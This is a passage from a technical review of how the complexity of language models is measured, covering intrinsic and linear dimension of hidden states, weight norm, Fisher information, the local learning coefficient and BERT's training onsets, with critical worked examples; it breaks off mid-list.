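To measure the complexity of form, Lee and colleagues compressed each dataset with gzip, which replaces repeated strings with short references. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the data, cannot be computed exactly, so they used the compressed size as a rough estimate. They correlated this size with each dimension, averaged over layers.

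The Spearman correlations for TwoNN were between −0.20 and 0.05 in the seven Pythia models. For PCA, they were between 0.86 and 0.96 in five of the models, 0.47 in the 70-million-parameter model and −0.50 in the 160-million-parameter model. In the paper's appendix, which reports the 17-word sentences separately, the correlations for PCA were between 0.81 and 1.00 in every model except the 160-million-parameter one, including 0.93 in Llama and 0.90 in Mistral. The highest correlation for TwoNN on those sentences was 0.48.

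Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that linear dimension encodes form and ID doesn't. But ID also fell with each increase in $k$, both among the coherent datasets and among the shuffled ones. Within each group of four, it ranked the datasets by how freely their words combine. The correlation across all eight can still be zero, as this invented but plausible ranking by ID shows (1 is the lowest value):

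| Dataset | Rank by gzip size | Rank by ID | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent, $k = 4$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Coherent, $k = 3$ | 2 | 6 | −4 | 16 |
| Coherent, $k = 2$ | 3 | 7 | −4 | 16 |
| Coherent, $k = 1$ | 4 | 8 | −4 | 16 |
| Shuffled, $k = 4$ | 5 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Shuffled, $k = 3$ | 6 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Shuffled, $k = 2$ | 7 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Shuffled, $k = 1$ | 8 | 5 | 3 | 9 |

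The squared rank differences add up to 84, so the Spearman correlation across all eight datasets is $1 - 6 \times 84/(8 \times 63) = 0$, even though it is exactly 1 within both the coherent group and the shuffled group. A correlation near zero can therefore mean that ID responds to form in both groups and also drops when the words are shuffled.

Other results in the paper fit this reading. When Lee and colleagues pooled grammars with different sentence lengths, the correlation between ID and gzip size rose to between 0.5 and 0.6 in the three Pythia models they plotted. Baroni and colleagues, who share an author with the Lee paper, cite it as evidence that ID correlates with n-gram diversity (the variety of short word sequences in a text), which is a property of form.

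### What happens near step 1,000

Lee and colleagues followed three sizes of Pythia through training, with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. On the plain coherent sentences, ID fell sharply shortly before step 1,000, and the layers then settled at different values. Around the same checkpoint, the models began to improve on seven benchmarks, which included school science questions, everyday physical reasoning and predicting the last word of a passage. (Chen and colleagues had seen a similar two-part shift in BERT.)

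The coincidence in time is weaker evidence than it appears. Pythia's published checkpoints jump from step 512 to step 1,000, so two changes several hundred steps apart can look simultaneous. The shift also appeared on shuffled sentences, on the Pile and in the PCA dimension, so the change in the models' geometry at this stage of training wasn't specific to sentences that make sense or to one kind of dimension.

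How ID appears to change during training also depends on which checkpoints one compares. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* describes the ID of Pythia on ordinary text as growing over training, with an increasingly pronounced peak across layers. This growth can be consistent with a brief dip in ID, because comparing early checkpoints with late ones skips over the dip.

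The differences between datasets are more informative about learning than the overall level. At the start of training, with random weights, both metrics already ranked the datasets by $k$, for both coherent and shuffled sentences. Even an untrained network turns different combinations of words into different vectors. So a correct ranking of the coherent datasets at the end of training is not, on its own, evidence that the model has learned anything about them.

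On shuffled text, the gap in ID between the $k = 1$ and $k = 4$ datasets became small around training step 1,000 and stayed small. For coherent sentences, the gap settled at about 25. The gap in PCA dimension on shuffled text did not shrink comparably.

The correlation between PCA dimension and gzip size was close to 1 in most layers at the start, dipped between about step 100 and step 1,000, and had recovered by the end. Lee and colleagues argue from this dip and recovery that the final correlation is learned, even though random weights produce a similar one. For TwoNN, almost no layer had a significant correlation at any checkpoint. These correlations mix coherent and shuffled datasets, though, so they have the same weakness as the correlations for the finished models.

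### Does one dimension track meaning and the other form?

Lee and colleagues explain the opposite responses with an idea from Recanatesi and colleagues' earlier work on predictive networks. A network that predicts what comes next has to represent a wide range of possible inputs, which spreads its vectors across many linear directions. It also has to extract the few underlying variables that help with prediction, which brings the vectors close to a curved surface of low dimension. On this view, linear dimension reflects the form of the input and ID reflects its meaning. Shuffling makes the form more complex and removes the sentence's meaning, so linear dimension rises and ID falls.

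The training results are consistent with ID tracking more than form. The shuffled datasets became alike in ID at about the time the models began to do well on language tasks. If ID tracked only form, the datasets should have stayed as distinct as they were at the start. Baroni and colleagues' experiment on nested clauses also gives some support, since ID rose with grammatical structure even though both versions of a sentence ended in the same verb.

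However, nobody measured the complexity of meaning. Lee and colleagues point out that it has no agreed definition, and assume that shuffled sentences have less of it. In the coherent datasets, meaning and form become more complex together, so only the comparison with shuffled text can separate them. The result of that comparison depends on the kind of point cloud. Viswanathan and colleagues found that shuffling raised the ID when the cloud consisted of all the tokens in one text. If ID measured the complexity of meaning in general, shuffling should have lowered it there too.

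Linear dimension also depends on how a model combines words, so it isn't a pure measure of form either. Suppose a model gave each four-word block its own fixed vector and added the vectors up. With three blocks and 50 versions of each, the sentences could span at most $3 \times 49 = 147$ directions, or 196 if the thirteenth slot varies separately. The measured PCA dimension at $k = 4$ grows by 357 for every 1,000 coordinates, so the wider models are far above this limit. The extra directions must come from interactions between blocks.

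Meaning may not explain why the shuffled datasets converge. A trained model may rely mostly on the last few words when the text makes no sense. Shuffling scatters the tied words across the sentence, so the ties would then have little effect on the last token's vector. Lee and colleagues didn't test this, but one could change early words in shuffled sentences and measure how far the last token's vector moves at each checkpoint.

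### The last word

Shuffling also changes which words come last. Every coherent sentence ends with one of 50 professions, so each profession ends about 200 of the 10,000 sentences in a sample. After shuffling, about 24% of the sentences end with "the" or "then". The rest end with one of roughly 650 other words, each of which ends about 12 sentences.

TwoNN uses small neighbourhoods, which should put both datasets in the local regime described by Osman and colleagues, where more distinct last words mean a lower ID. The variety of last words could therefore lower the ID of shuffled sentences even if meaning played no part. This objection is an inference from the two studies together and appears in neither. Lee and colleagues report no experiment that keeps the last words the same while shuffling the rest.

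The size of the effect is hard to predict. In the smallest neighbourhood they tested, Osman and colleagues compared the 8th and 16th neighbours, so applying their result to TwoNN is an extrapolation. The sentences that end in "the" or "then" also form much larger groups than the sentences for any profession, which should offset part of the drop in ID.

A larger set of last words could also raise the linear dimension. The average vectors for 50 last words span at most 49 directions, while those for 650 can span up to 649. But the gap in PCA dimension between coherent and shuffled sentences grew with the width of the model, by about 160 directions per 1,000 coordinates at $k = 1$, which a fixed number of extra words doesn't explain by itself.

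Two existing results help to judge the objection. In one, Lee and colleagues varied sentence length from 5 to 17 words. The gap in ID between coherent and shuffled text was close to zero at five words and grew with length. Shuffling a five-word sentence already raises the number of possible last words from 50 to about 150, so some gap should have appeared there if vocabulary were the main cause. The growth with length fits either explanation, because longer sentences have more slots and so more words that can end up last.

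*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase* also reports a drop in ID for scrambled text. It cut up both intact and scrambled text without regard to sentence boundaries, so the last words in both conditions came from roughly the same frequency distribution. This is good evidence that shuffling can reduce the ID of last-token clouds for reasons other than vocabulary, but it doesn't show how much of the reduction in the artificial grammar is due to the change in last words.

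The objection doesn't affect comparisons between different values of $k$. Coherent sentences end in the same 50 professions at every $k$, each equally often, and the shuffled datasets also share the same distribution of last words. So it remains true that both dimensions fall as coupling increases, and that the shuffled datasets lose their differences during training.

A direct test would shuffle only the first 16 words of each sentence and leave the profession at the end. If the ID still fell by as much, the last words could not be the cause.

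## Complexity measured on weights and the loss around them

Metrics of the weights don't use hidden states, so the choice of last words can't affect them, but those that also use the loss still depend on a sample of text.

### The weight norm

The weight norm (the square root of the sum of all squared weights) takes seconds to compute. Chen and colleagues tracked it throughout BERT's training.

The norm's weakness is that different weights can compute the same function. Consider a network with one weight in each of two layers, $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$. Multiplying the first weight by 10 and dividing the second by 10 gives $0.3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(20x)$. The two factors cancel because $\mathrm{ReLU}(10z) = 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, so both networks output $6x$ for positive $x$ and 0 otherwise. But the norm rises from $\sqrt{13} \approx 3.6$ to $\sqrt{400.09} \approx 20.0$. The same rescaling works on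 whole layers of ReLU units if the first layer's biases are multiplied by the same factor as its weights.

Many transformers use smoother functions than ReLU, for which the factors don't cancel exactly. But attention weights can usually be rescaled exactly. An attention score is a product of two vectors, the query and the key, so multiplying the query weights by 10 and dividing the key weights by 10 leaves every score unchanged. Rescaling could therefore reverse a ranking of two models by weight norm without changing either model's predictions.

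Training doesn't rescale layers at random, so the norm can still be informative within one run. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, favours the rescaled version with the smallest norm, which in the example has both weights equal to $\sqrt{6}$. A difference in norm between models trained with different settings may reflect little more than those settings.

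### Fisher information and its shortcut

Fisher information measures how strongly a model's predictions react to small changes in its weights. If we shift the weights by a small vector $\delta$, the predictions move away from the original ones by a Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average extra surprisal from using the shifted model on text drawn from the original) of about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta,$$

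where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. Researchers usually report its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, which adds up the sensitivity to each weight.

The trace also equals the average squared length of the gradient of $\log p(y \mid x)$, where the next token $y$ is drawn from the model's own predictions. A common shortcut uses the actual next token instead, because training already computes that gradient. Averaging the gradients over a batch before squaring takes even less compute.

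The difference appears in a model of a coin with a single weight $w$, which predicts heads with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$. The gradient of the log-likelihood is $1-p$ for heads and $-p$ for tails, so the Fisher information is $p(1-p)$.

| Predicted heads | Actual heads | Fisher information | Squared gradients, real outcomes | Square of the average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
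| 90% | 50% | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The shortcut agrees with the true value when the predictions match the data. When the model is confidently wrong, as in the second row, the shortcut is more than four times too high. A spike in the shortcut during training may therefore mean that the model briefly made bad predictions, not that its predictions became more sensitive. The version that takes less compute is zero for a model that fits the data perfectly, whatever its Fisher information.

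Rescaling changes the Fisher trace too. If the output of $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ is the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, the trace at $x = 1$ is $3^2 + 2^2 = 13$. For the rescaled network, $0.3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(20x)$, it is $0.3^2 + 20^2 = 400.09$.

One remedy is to measure each change relative to the typical size of the weights, but that size changes during training. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, computed the Fisher trace for all 144 attention heads and MLPs of Pythia-1B at 154 checkpoints, on a task of closing nested brackets. They measured changes relative to the weights' size at the final checkpoint. Every component's trace fell, by a median factor of 9.4, then rose again late in training.

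They also give values for seven components in units of the weights' current size, and six ended higher than they began. For one attention head that helps pick the right bracket, the trace rose at each of the six checkpoints listed, from 0.002 at the start to 0.050 at the end. Only the unit differs between the two measurements, so the weights must have grown, and a change the size of a typical weight was much smaller at step 0 than at the end. Whether Fisher information rises or falls as Pythia learns therefore depends on the unit.

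### Training in a random subspace

Parameter-space intrinsic dimension is a count of directions in weight space and has no necessary connection with the ID of hidden states. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, introduced it. They froze a network's $D$ starting weights $\theta_0$ and a random matrix $P$ with $d$ columns, and set

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz.$$

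They trained only the $d$ numbers in $z$, repeating with larger $d$ until the network performed well enough.

Their toy problem has 1,000 weights, of which the first hundred must sum to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. These ten constraints leave 990 directions in which the weights can move freely. Random subspaces solve the problem once their dimension $d$ reaches 10.

Real tasks have no such clear point of success, so Li and colleagues counted a network as successful if it reached 90% of the performance of ordinary training. If ordinary training reaches an accuracy of 85%, the threshold is 76.5%. They also tried requiring the full performance, but the resulting dimension varied widely. It could be nearly as high as $D$ when the ordinary network was very well tuned, and much lower when the restriction happened to improve accuracy a little.

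A network with 199,210 weights that classified handwritten digits had an intrinsic dimension of about 750. Across 20 such networks of different widths and depths, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33, so the extra weights mostly added redundancy.

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) applied the method to pretrained models in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. Here $\theta_0$ is the pretrained weights, and the dimension is the number of directions needed to learn a new task from those weights. They used a plain version and one in which some of the $d$ numbers set a separate scale for each layer. The table gives both for two tasks, MRPC (recognising paraphrases) and QQP (recognising equivalent questions).

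| Model | MRPC, plain | MRPC, layer scales | QQP, plain | QQP, layer scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,861 | 1,608 | 9,295 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 2,493 | 1,037 | 1,389 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 322 | 207 | 774 | 774 |

These are tiny numbers for models with hundreds of millions of weights. On MRPC, BERT-Large has a higher dimension than BERT-Base in the plain version but a lower one with layer scales. Noise may partly explain this reversal, since each value depends on where one curve crosses a threshold.

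Aghajanyan and colleagues then retrained RoBERTa-Base from scratch for 200,000 steps and measured the intrinsic dimension every 10,000 steps on six tasks. It fell steadily on all six and was lower throughout for easier tasks. The dimension fell even though the threshold rose, since the threshold was always 90% of the accuracy the same checkpoint reached with ordinary fine-tuning, and better checkpoints reached higher accuracy. Some curves start late because the earliest checkpoints could not learn the harder tasks.

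The result reflects how much a model still has to learn for the next task, not how complex the pretrained model is. Among more than a dozen finished models, larger ones tended to have a lower dimension on MRPC. This makes little sense if the dimension measures the complexity of the models themselves, but it is natural if larger models start closer to a solution.

The finding later led to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a widely used method that fine-tunes a model through small low-rank changes to its weight matrices. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) write in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that it is unclear how this dimension relates to the effective dimension of the full pretrained model.

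### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes the trained model itself. Lau, Furman and colleagues (*The Local Learning Coefficient*, 2023) developed it from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe founded for models in which many weight settings compute the same function.

Let $w^*$ be a minimum of the loss, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of that minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks,

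$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. The multiplicity $m$ is a whole number, often 1, in which case the logarithm disappears. Informally, $\lambda$ is the number of extra bits of precision the weights need to halve an already small error.

For the loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the weights within the tolerance fill a disc of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Its area is $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$.

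For the loss $(w_1w_2)^2$, the condition is $|w_1w_2| \le \sqrt{\epsilon}$. The region is a cross that runs along both axes, because the loss is zero whenever either weight is zero. Inside the square from −1 to 1, its area is

$$4\sqrt{\epsilon}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right),$$

so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$.

| Tolerance $\epsilon$ | Area for $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | Area for $(w_1w_2)^2$ |
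|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 0.031 | 1.32 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.00031 | 0.224 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.0000031 | 0.032 |

Each time the tolerance shrinks by a factor of 100, the disc's area does too. The cross's area shrinks by a factor of only about 6 or 7, which slowly approaches 10 as the logarithm matters less. Both losses have two weights, but a much larger area of weight settings keeps the second loss within the tolerance.

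If the loss has an ordinary bowl shape in $d$ weights, $\lambda$ is $d/2$. A direction in which the loss doesn't change adds nothing to $\lambda$, and one in which it rises only as the fourth power adds 1/4 instead of 1/2. Curvature alone isn't enough to determine $\lambda$, because at the centre of the cross all second derivatives of the loss are zero, so a count of curved directions would give 0.

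Rescaling layers doesn't change the LLC. Lau and colleagues prove that any smooth, reversible change of coordinates multiplies the volume by a bounded factor, which doesn't affect the exponent. Their estimates also stayed constant when they rescaled a small ReLU network over eight orders of magnitude. However, they had to adjust the sampler by hand to match each rescaling.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

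Nobody can compute such a volume directly for billions of weights. The estimator instead lets the weights wander around $w^*$ and records how much the loss rises. It draws weights with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-n\beta L(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right),$$

where $L$ is the loss and $n$ the number of training examples. A higher inverse temperature $\beta$ keeps the samples at lower loss, and a higher $\gamma$ keeps them closer to $w^*$. The estimate is

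$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\text{average loss of the samples} - L(w^*)\right).$$

The case with no $\gamma$ term and $m = 1$ shows why this works. If the volume of parameter space with excess loss below $e$ grows as $e^\lambda$, the probability density of $e$ among the samples is proportional to $e^{\lambda-1}\exp(-n\beta e)$. This is a gamma distribution with mean $\lambda/(n\beta)$, so multiplying the mean by $n\beta$ gives $\lambda$.

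In practice, the samples come from stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to ordinary training steps. Lau and colleagues tested the resulting LLC estimates on deep linear networks, where theory gives the true value, and found them accurate for up to 100 million weights. No such check against a known value exists for language models. For an image classifier, they found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave a lower LLC and better test accuracy.

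### Rises and falls in small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. They divided training into stages at the points where the LLC curve flattened, then looked for changes in the model within each stage.

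The LLC rose during the first 900 steps, while the model learned which token tends to follow which, and kept rising until step 6,500, as the model learned common sequences of three and four tokens. It then fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500. An induction circuit, a set of attention heads that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it, formed during this stage and the next. Hoogland and colleagues don't know why the LLC fell while the model was building a new mechanism, but suggest that interaction between heads may be involved.

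A second transformer, with about 50,000 weights, learned to fit linear relationships from examples in its input. Its LLC fell from step 40,000 to step 320,000, while many weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero. Changes to many other weights then stopped affecting the output, which would lower the LLC. The model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones.

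The stages were similar in repeated runs. But the theory defines the LLC at a minimum of the loss, and a model in mid-training isn't at one. If the sampler finds nearby weights with lower loss, the estimate drops and can become negative. Hoogland and colleagues used a strong $\gamma$ to get stable estimates, but these may still be inaccurate.

Singular learning theory does predict a rise in the LLC as the data accumulate. In Bayesian learning, the preferred solution is roughly the one with the smallest

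$$nL + \lambda \ln n.$$

Suppose one solution has a loss of 3.00 and an LLC of 100, and another has a loss of 2.99 and an LLC of 200. With 100,000 examples, the second solution's loss term is 1,000 lower but its complexity term is 1,151 higher, so the simpler solution has the lower total. With a million examples, the second solution's loss term is 10,000 lower and its complexity term is only 1,382 higher, so it has the lower total. With more data, the same reduction in loss therefore justifies a larger increase in complexity. A fall in the LLC at constant loss would also reduce the total, so the formula allows the LLC to fall as well as rise. Whether gradient descent follows the same rule is an empirical question.

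### The LLC and compressibility in Pythia

If the loss stays low across a large region around a model's weights, rounding those weights should raise it only slightly. Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. They restricted every weight to a small set of evenly spaced values and found how many values each checkpoint needed to keep the increase in loss below 0.5. This tolerance is generous, since it lets the typical probability of the correct token fall by about 40% if the loss uses natural logarithms.

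Checkpoints with a higher LLC needed more values. Linear fits to this relation had an $R^2$ of at least 0.98 (1 is a perfect fit), but Urdshals and colleagues left some checkpoints out of the fits. The LLC rose smoothly with training in all but the three smallest models, which have up to 70 million parameters.

Results for other kinds of compression were less consistent. With low-rank approximations of the weight matrices, checkpoints with a higher LLC mostly tolerated less compression, but in the 6.9-billion-parameter model this relation flattened out late in training. Adding random noise proportional to each weight gave largely the expected results. Adding noise of one fixed size did not, probably because the weights had changed in size. The curves for removing attention heads were too irregular to compare with the LLC.

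The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because both quantities mostly rise with training. The number of values needed looks much the same when plotted against the training step instead. A better test would compare differently trained models at the same training step.

The estimates are also implausibly small. They are in the hundreds for models with up to billions of weights. According to the formula that Urdshals and colleagues derive, the bits needed per weight are about

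$$\frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon}.$$

With $\lambda = 500$, a billion weights and a tolerance of 0.5, this comes to half a millionth of a bit. The formula leaves out constants, but including them would not confirm that it predicts how many bits a model needs. The experiment supports only the formula's ranking of the checkpoints, not the values it gives.

The sampler's settings probably account for part of this. In a bowl-shaped loss, a direction with curvature $\mu$ contributes

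$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta\,\mu}{n\beta\,\mu + \gamma}$$

to the estimate. Urdshals and colleagues used $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 300$, so a direction with a curvature of 10 counts for 1/4 instead of 1/2, and one with a curvature of 0.1 for only 0.005. They also ran 100 to 200 sampling steps, whereas Lau and colleagues ran 10,000 to 50,000 in their tests on linear networks and warn that too few steps lead to underestimates.

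*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes a trade-off in choosing the temperature: a high $n\beta$ reduces the bias but makes the estimate noisier, while a low one may let the sampler escape into a different valley. It suggests estimating at several temperatures and extrapolating.

Ji and colleagues found a more serious problem with Pythia-1B. Under standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the region around the trained model. When $\gamma$ was strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflected almost nothing but $\gamma$. They therefore restricted their samples to a region where the predictions stayed nearly the same.

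Within that region the loss was almost exactly quadratic, so the LLC estimate was a soft count of steep directions, similar to the soft rank in *Flatness After All?*. The correction for everything beyond curvature was about 0.03% at a typical setting. This weakens the main reason for using the LLC, which is that it captures what curvature misses.

The count never settled on a value either. Each tenfold increase in inverse temperature raised it about fourfold at first, and by more after that, as shallower directions came into range. An LLC estimate for a language model therefore depends on the inverse temperature, just as an ID estimate depends on the neighbourhood size. Urdshals and colleagues compare only checkpoints of the same model, using identical estimation settings and hoping the bias is the same for all of them. They had to use different step sizes for different model sizes, so their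 estimates can't be used to rank a small Pythia against a large one.

Ji and colleagues also compared the LLC of each attention head and MLP at the final checkpoint with the effect of removing it. The Spearman correlation between the two was 0.64 on the artificial bracket strings and 0.16 on brackets in natural text. So a metric of the weights can depend on the choice of text almost as much as a metric of the hidden states does.

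### The optimiser's path

Another measure is the fractal dimension of the path that the weights take late in training, when they continue to fluctuate. It is estimated by treating the weights' positions at successive steps as a point cloud in weight space. Theoretical work had linked a higher dimension to a larger generalisation gap, and Birdal and colleagues found in 2021 that the two were correlated in image networks.

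Tan and colleagues tested fractal dimension further in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (2024). It failed to predict generalisation for networks trained from poor starting weights. Even the norm of the final weights correlated more strongly with the generalisation gap than fractal dimension did.

### Which measures should rise as a model learns

The weight norm should usually rise during training until weight decay balances the growth. Once a model ranks the correct token first, larger weights can lower the loss further by raising that token's probability.

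The LLC should rise overall, with occasional falls, because a model that makes finer distinctions depends on more precise weights. For the same reason, the model should become harder to compress.

Fisher information may rise or fall during training. It grows as more of the output depends on a given weight, but it shrinks as predictions become more certain (in the coin model, from 0.25 at even odds to 0.09 at 90%). As the weights grow, a change of fixed size also has less effect on the output.

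The parameter-space dimension of new tasks should fall during pretraining, since the weights move closer to solutions for many of them. This is compatible with a rising LLC, because a model that has learned more can need adjustment in fewer dimensions to learn a new task. The evidence for the fall comes from RoBERTa and that for the rise mainly from Pythia, so a direct test would repeat the random-subspace experiment on Pythia's checkpoints.

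## Complexity measured along pretraining runs

To see how these measures change during training, Chen and colleagues computed the TwoNN dimension of BERT's hidden states, an approximation of Fisher information, and the weight norm on the same checkpoints. They also intervened in training, which let them test a causal claim.

The researchers trained BERT-Base, which has 12 layers and vectors of 768 coordinates, on books and Wikipedia, using three random seeds. They planned a million steps per run, but training became numerically unstable for at least one seed, so their analysis ends at step 300,000.

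### Two onsets in BERT

In "birds build ugly nests", the word "ugly" depends on "nests" and "nests" depends on "build". Some of BERT's attention heads come to specialise in such relations. For example, one head may link adjectives to their nouns, and another may link objects to their verbs. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. To measure it, they treated the word that shares the most attention with a given word as a head's prediction of what that word depends on. They kept the most accurate head for each grammatical relation. The score is the percentage of words in 1,000 newspaper documents for which these heads' predictions are correct.

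Grammatical ability was measured separately with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and the same sentence ending in "himself". The model is right when it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

In all three runs the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The attention score jumped near the start of this drop and then levelled off. BLiMP accuracy turned upwards later, while the loss was still falling. Chen and colleagues call the first turn the structure onset and the second the capabilities onset. They define an onset of a curve $f$ as the step $t$ that maximises

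$$[f(t+\Delta) - f(t)] - [f(t) - f(t-\Delta)],$$

which is the gain over the next $\Delta$ steps minus the gain over the last $\Delta$. Suppose a score is 0.15, 0.17, 0.45 and 0.50 at steps 15,000, 20,000, 25,000 and 30,000. With $\Delta$ at 5,000, the formula gives 0.26 at step 20,000 and −0.23 at step 25,000, so the onset is at 20,000. Every curve has a maximum of this kind, even a smooth one, so the formula dates a sudden change but can't establish that there was one.

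Accuracy can jump even when the underlying probabilities change gradually, because an answer counts as correct only once it becomes more probable than the alternative. Chen and colleagues therefore replaced both scores with continuous versions, and the jumps remained. The jumps also remained when they measured training progress by the weight norm or by the distance the weights had travelled instead of by steps.

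### Three metrics between the onsets

Chen and colleagues computed the TwoNN dimension from the vector of the marker at the start of each text, using cosine distance. Cosine distance halves the estimate at every checkpoint, so it doesn't change the shape of the curve.

The intrinsic dimension fell for most of training, especially steeply just before the structure onset. It rose abruptly between the structure onset and the capabilities onset, then fell again for the rest of the run. The Fisher shortcut also rose sharply while the attention structure formed, then declined slowly from the capabilities onset. The weight norm rose throughout, and faster after the capabilities onset.

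These curves give the following answers to the question of which of two checkpoints is more complex:

| Checkpoints compared | TwoNN | Fisher shortcut | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure onset and capabilities onset | The later | The later | The later |
| Step 50,000 and step 300,000 | The earlier | The earlier | The later |

The three metrics agree during the short window between the onsets but disagree during the long stretch that follows. A researcher using only the weight norm would conclude that BERT grows more complex throughout, while one using only TwoNN would conclude that it mostly gets simpler.

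The agreement within the window is weaker evidence than it would be if the three metrics were independent. The shortcut is the squared length of the gradient of the loss. In plain gradient descent, a small step lowers the loss by about that squared length times the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. A steep fall in the loss therefore goes with a large value of the shortcut almost by definition. BERT's optimiser rescales the gradient for each weight, which weakens this connection but doesn't remove it. TwoNN has no such built-in link to the loss, so its rise is more informative than the shortcut.

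Chen and colleagues call the window a memorisation phase and the decline after it a compression phase, following Information Bottleneck theory. They note that finding a memorisation phase in the middle of training is new, since earlier work had placed it at the start. Their evidence for memorisation is the rise in the metrics, not a measurement of how much training text the model had stored.

### Suppressing and promoting the structure

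The attention structure appears before the grammatical ability, but it could still be a by-product of training that the ability doesn't need. To test this, Chen and colleagues added a loss term equal to a constant $\lambda$ times the attention between grammatically related words. A positive $\lambda$ penalises that attention and suppresses the structure, while a negative one promotes it. The table gives averages over three seeds, first at step 100,000 and then at step 300,000. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on GLUE, a set of language tasks.

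| Training | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77, 1.55 | 0.74, 0.74 | 0.74, 0.75 |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39, 2.17 | 0.59, 0.63 | 0.74, 0.77 |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02, 1.76 | 0.69, 0.73 | 0.67, 0.62 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75, 1.55 | 0.74, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.76 |

When the structure was suppressed throughout training, neither onset clearly appeared, and BLiMP accuracy ended lower. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for complex grammar. The direction of the effect is clear, but its size is uncertain. The gap in BLiMP accuracy is a little under two standard errors at both checkpoints, and the suppressed model's accuracy of 0.62 is well above chance. On GLUE, the suppressed model had nearly caught up with the normally trained one by step 300,000.

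Promoting the structure helped early in training but did harm later, so more of it is not always better, even if some is needed. At step 100,000 the loss was 2.39, which means the model typically assigned the right word a probability of about 9%, compared with 17% in ordinary training (assuming natural logarithms).

The suppressed runs also had their own break in the loss, at around step 6,000. Chen and colleagues take this as the start of an alternative strategy that relies more on distant words in the text than on grammatical neighbours. Stopping the suppression during this break gave the worst models. When suppression stopped at step 3,000, the loss at step 100,000 was slightly lower than with ordinary training, but the advantage had disappeared by step 300,000. Chen and colleagues had picked step 3,000 from several settings because it gave the lowest loss at step 100,000, so part of the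 advantage may come from the selection.

Comparing finished models would have missed the role of the structure. Across 25 BERT models that differ only in their seeds, the attention score correlated with neither the loss nor BLiMP accuracy. (The reported $R^2$ values, −2,821 and −317, can't come from an ordinary fitted line, for which $R^2$ lies between 0 and 1, but according to Chen and colleagues, the plotted points show no relation either.) This is compatible with the experiment if a model needs only a certain amount of the structure and all 25 had enough. In the runs with promoted structure, the capabilities onset came before the attention score had levelled off, which also suggests that a model only needs to reach some threshold.

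Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the added term may have changed more than the structure it targets. Still, the capabilities onset followed the structure onset even when they shifted the structure onset to other points in training, which is evidence that a TwoNN curve from an undisturbed run could not have provided. But the experiment is about attention, and their complexity curves come only from ordinary runs. Nobody held the dimension down between the onsets to see whether grammar would still develop, so the rise in dimension may be a cause of the new ability, a result of it, or neither.

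### Collapse, expansion and compression

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked two linear measures through the training of models that predict the next token. (This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who trained networks in random subspaces.) They ran 15,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens through checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo-2 and kept the last token's vector from the last layer. From each checkpoint's vectors they computed the decay exponent of the eigenvalues and a quantity they call RankMe. Their formula uses shares of variance rather than of singular values, so their results are not comparable with standard RankMe values.

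In Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and in OLMo-2 with 1 and 7 billion, they found the same sequence:

1. The cloud collapses onto a few directions. RankMe falls quickly and the decay exponent rises.
2. The cloud expands into many directions, and RankMe grows to two or three times its earlier value. Li and colleagues call this the entropy-seeking phase.
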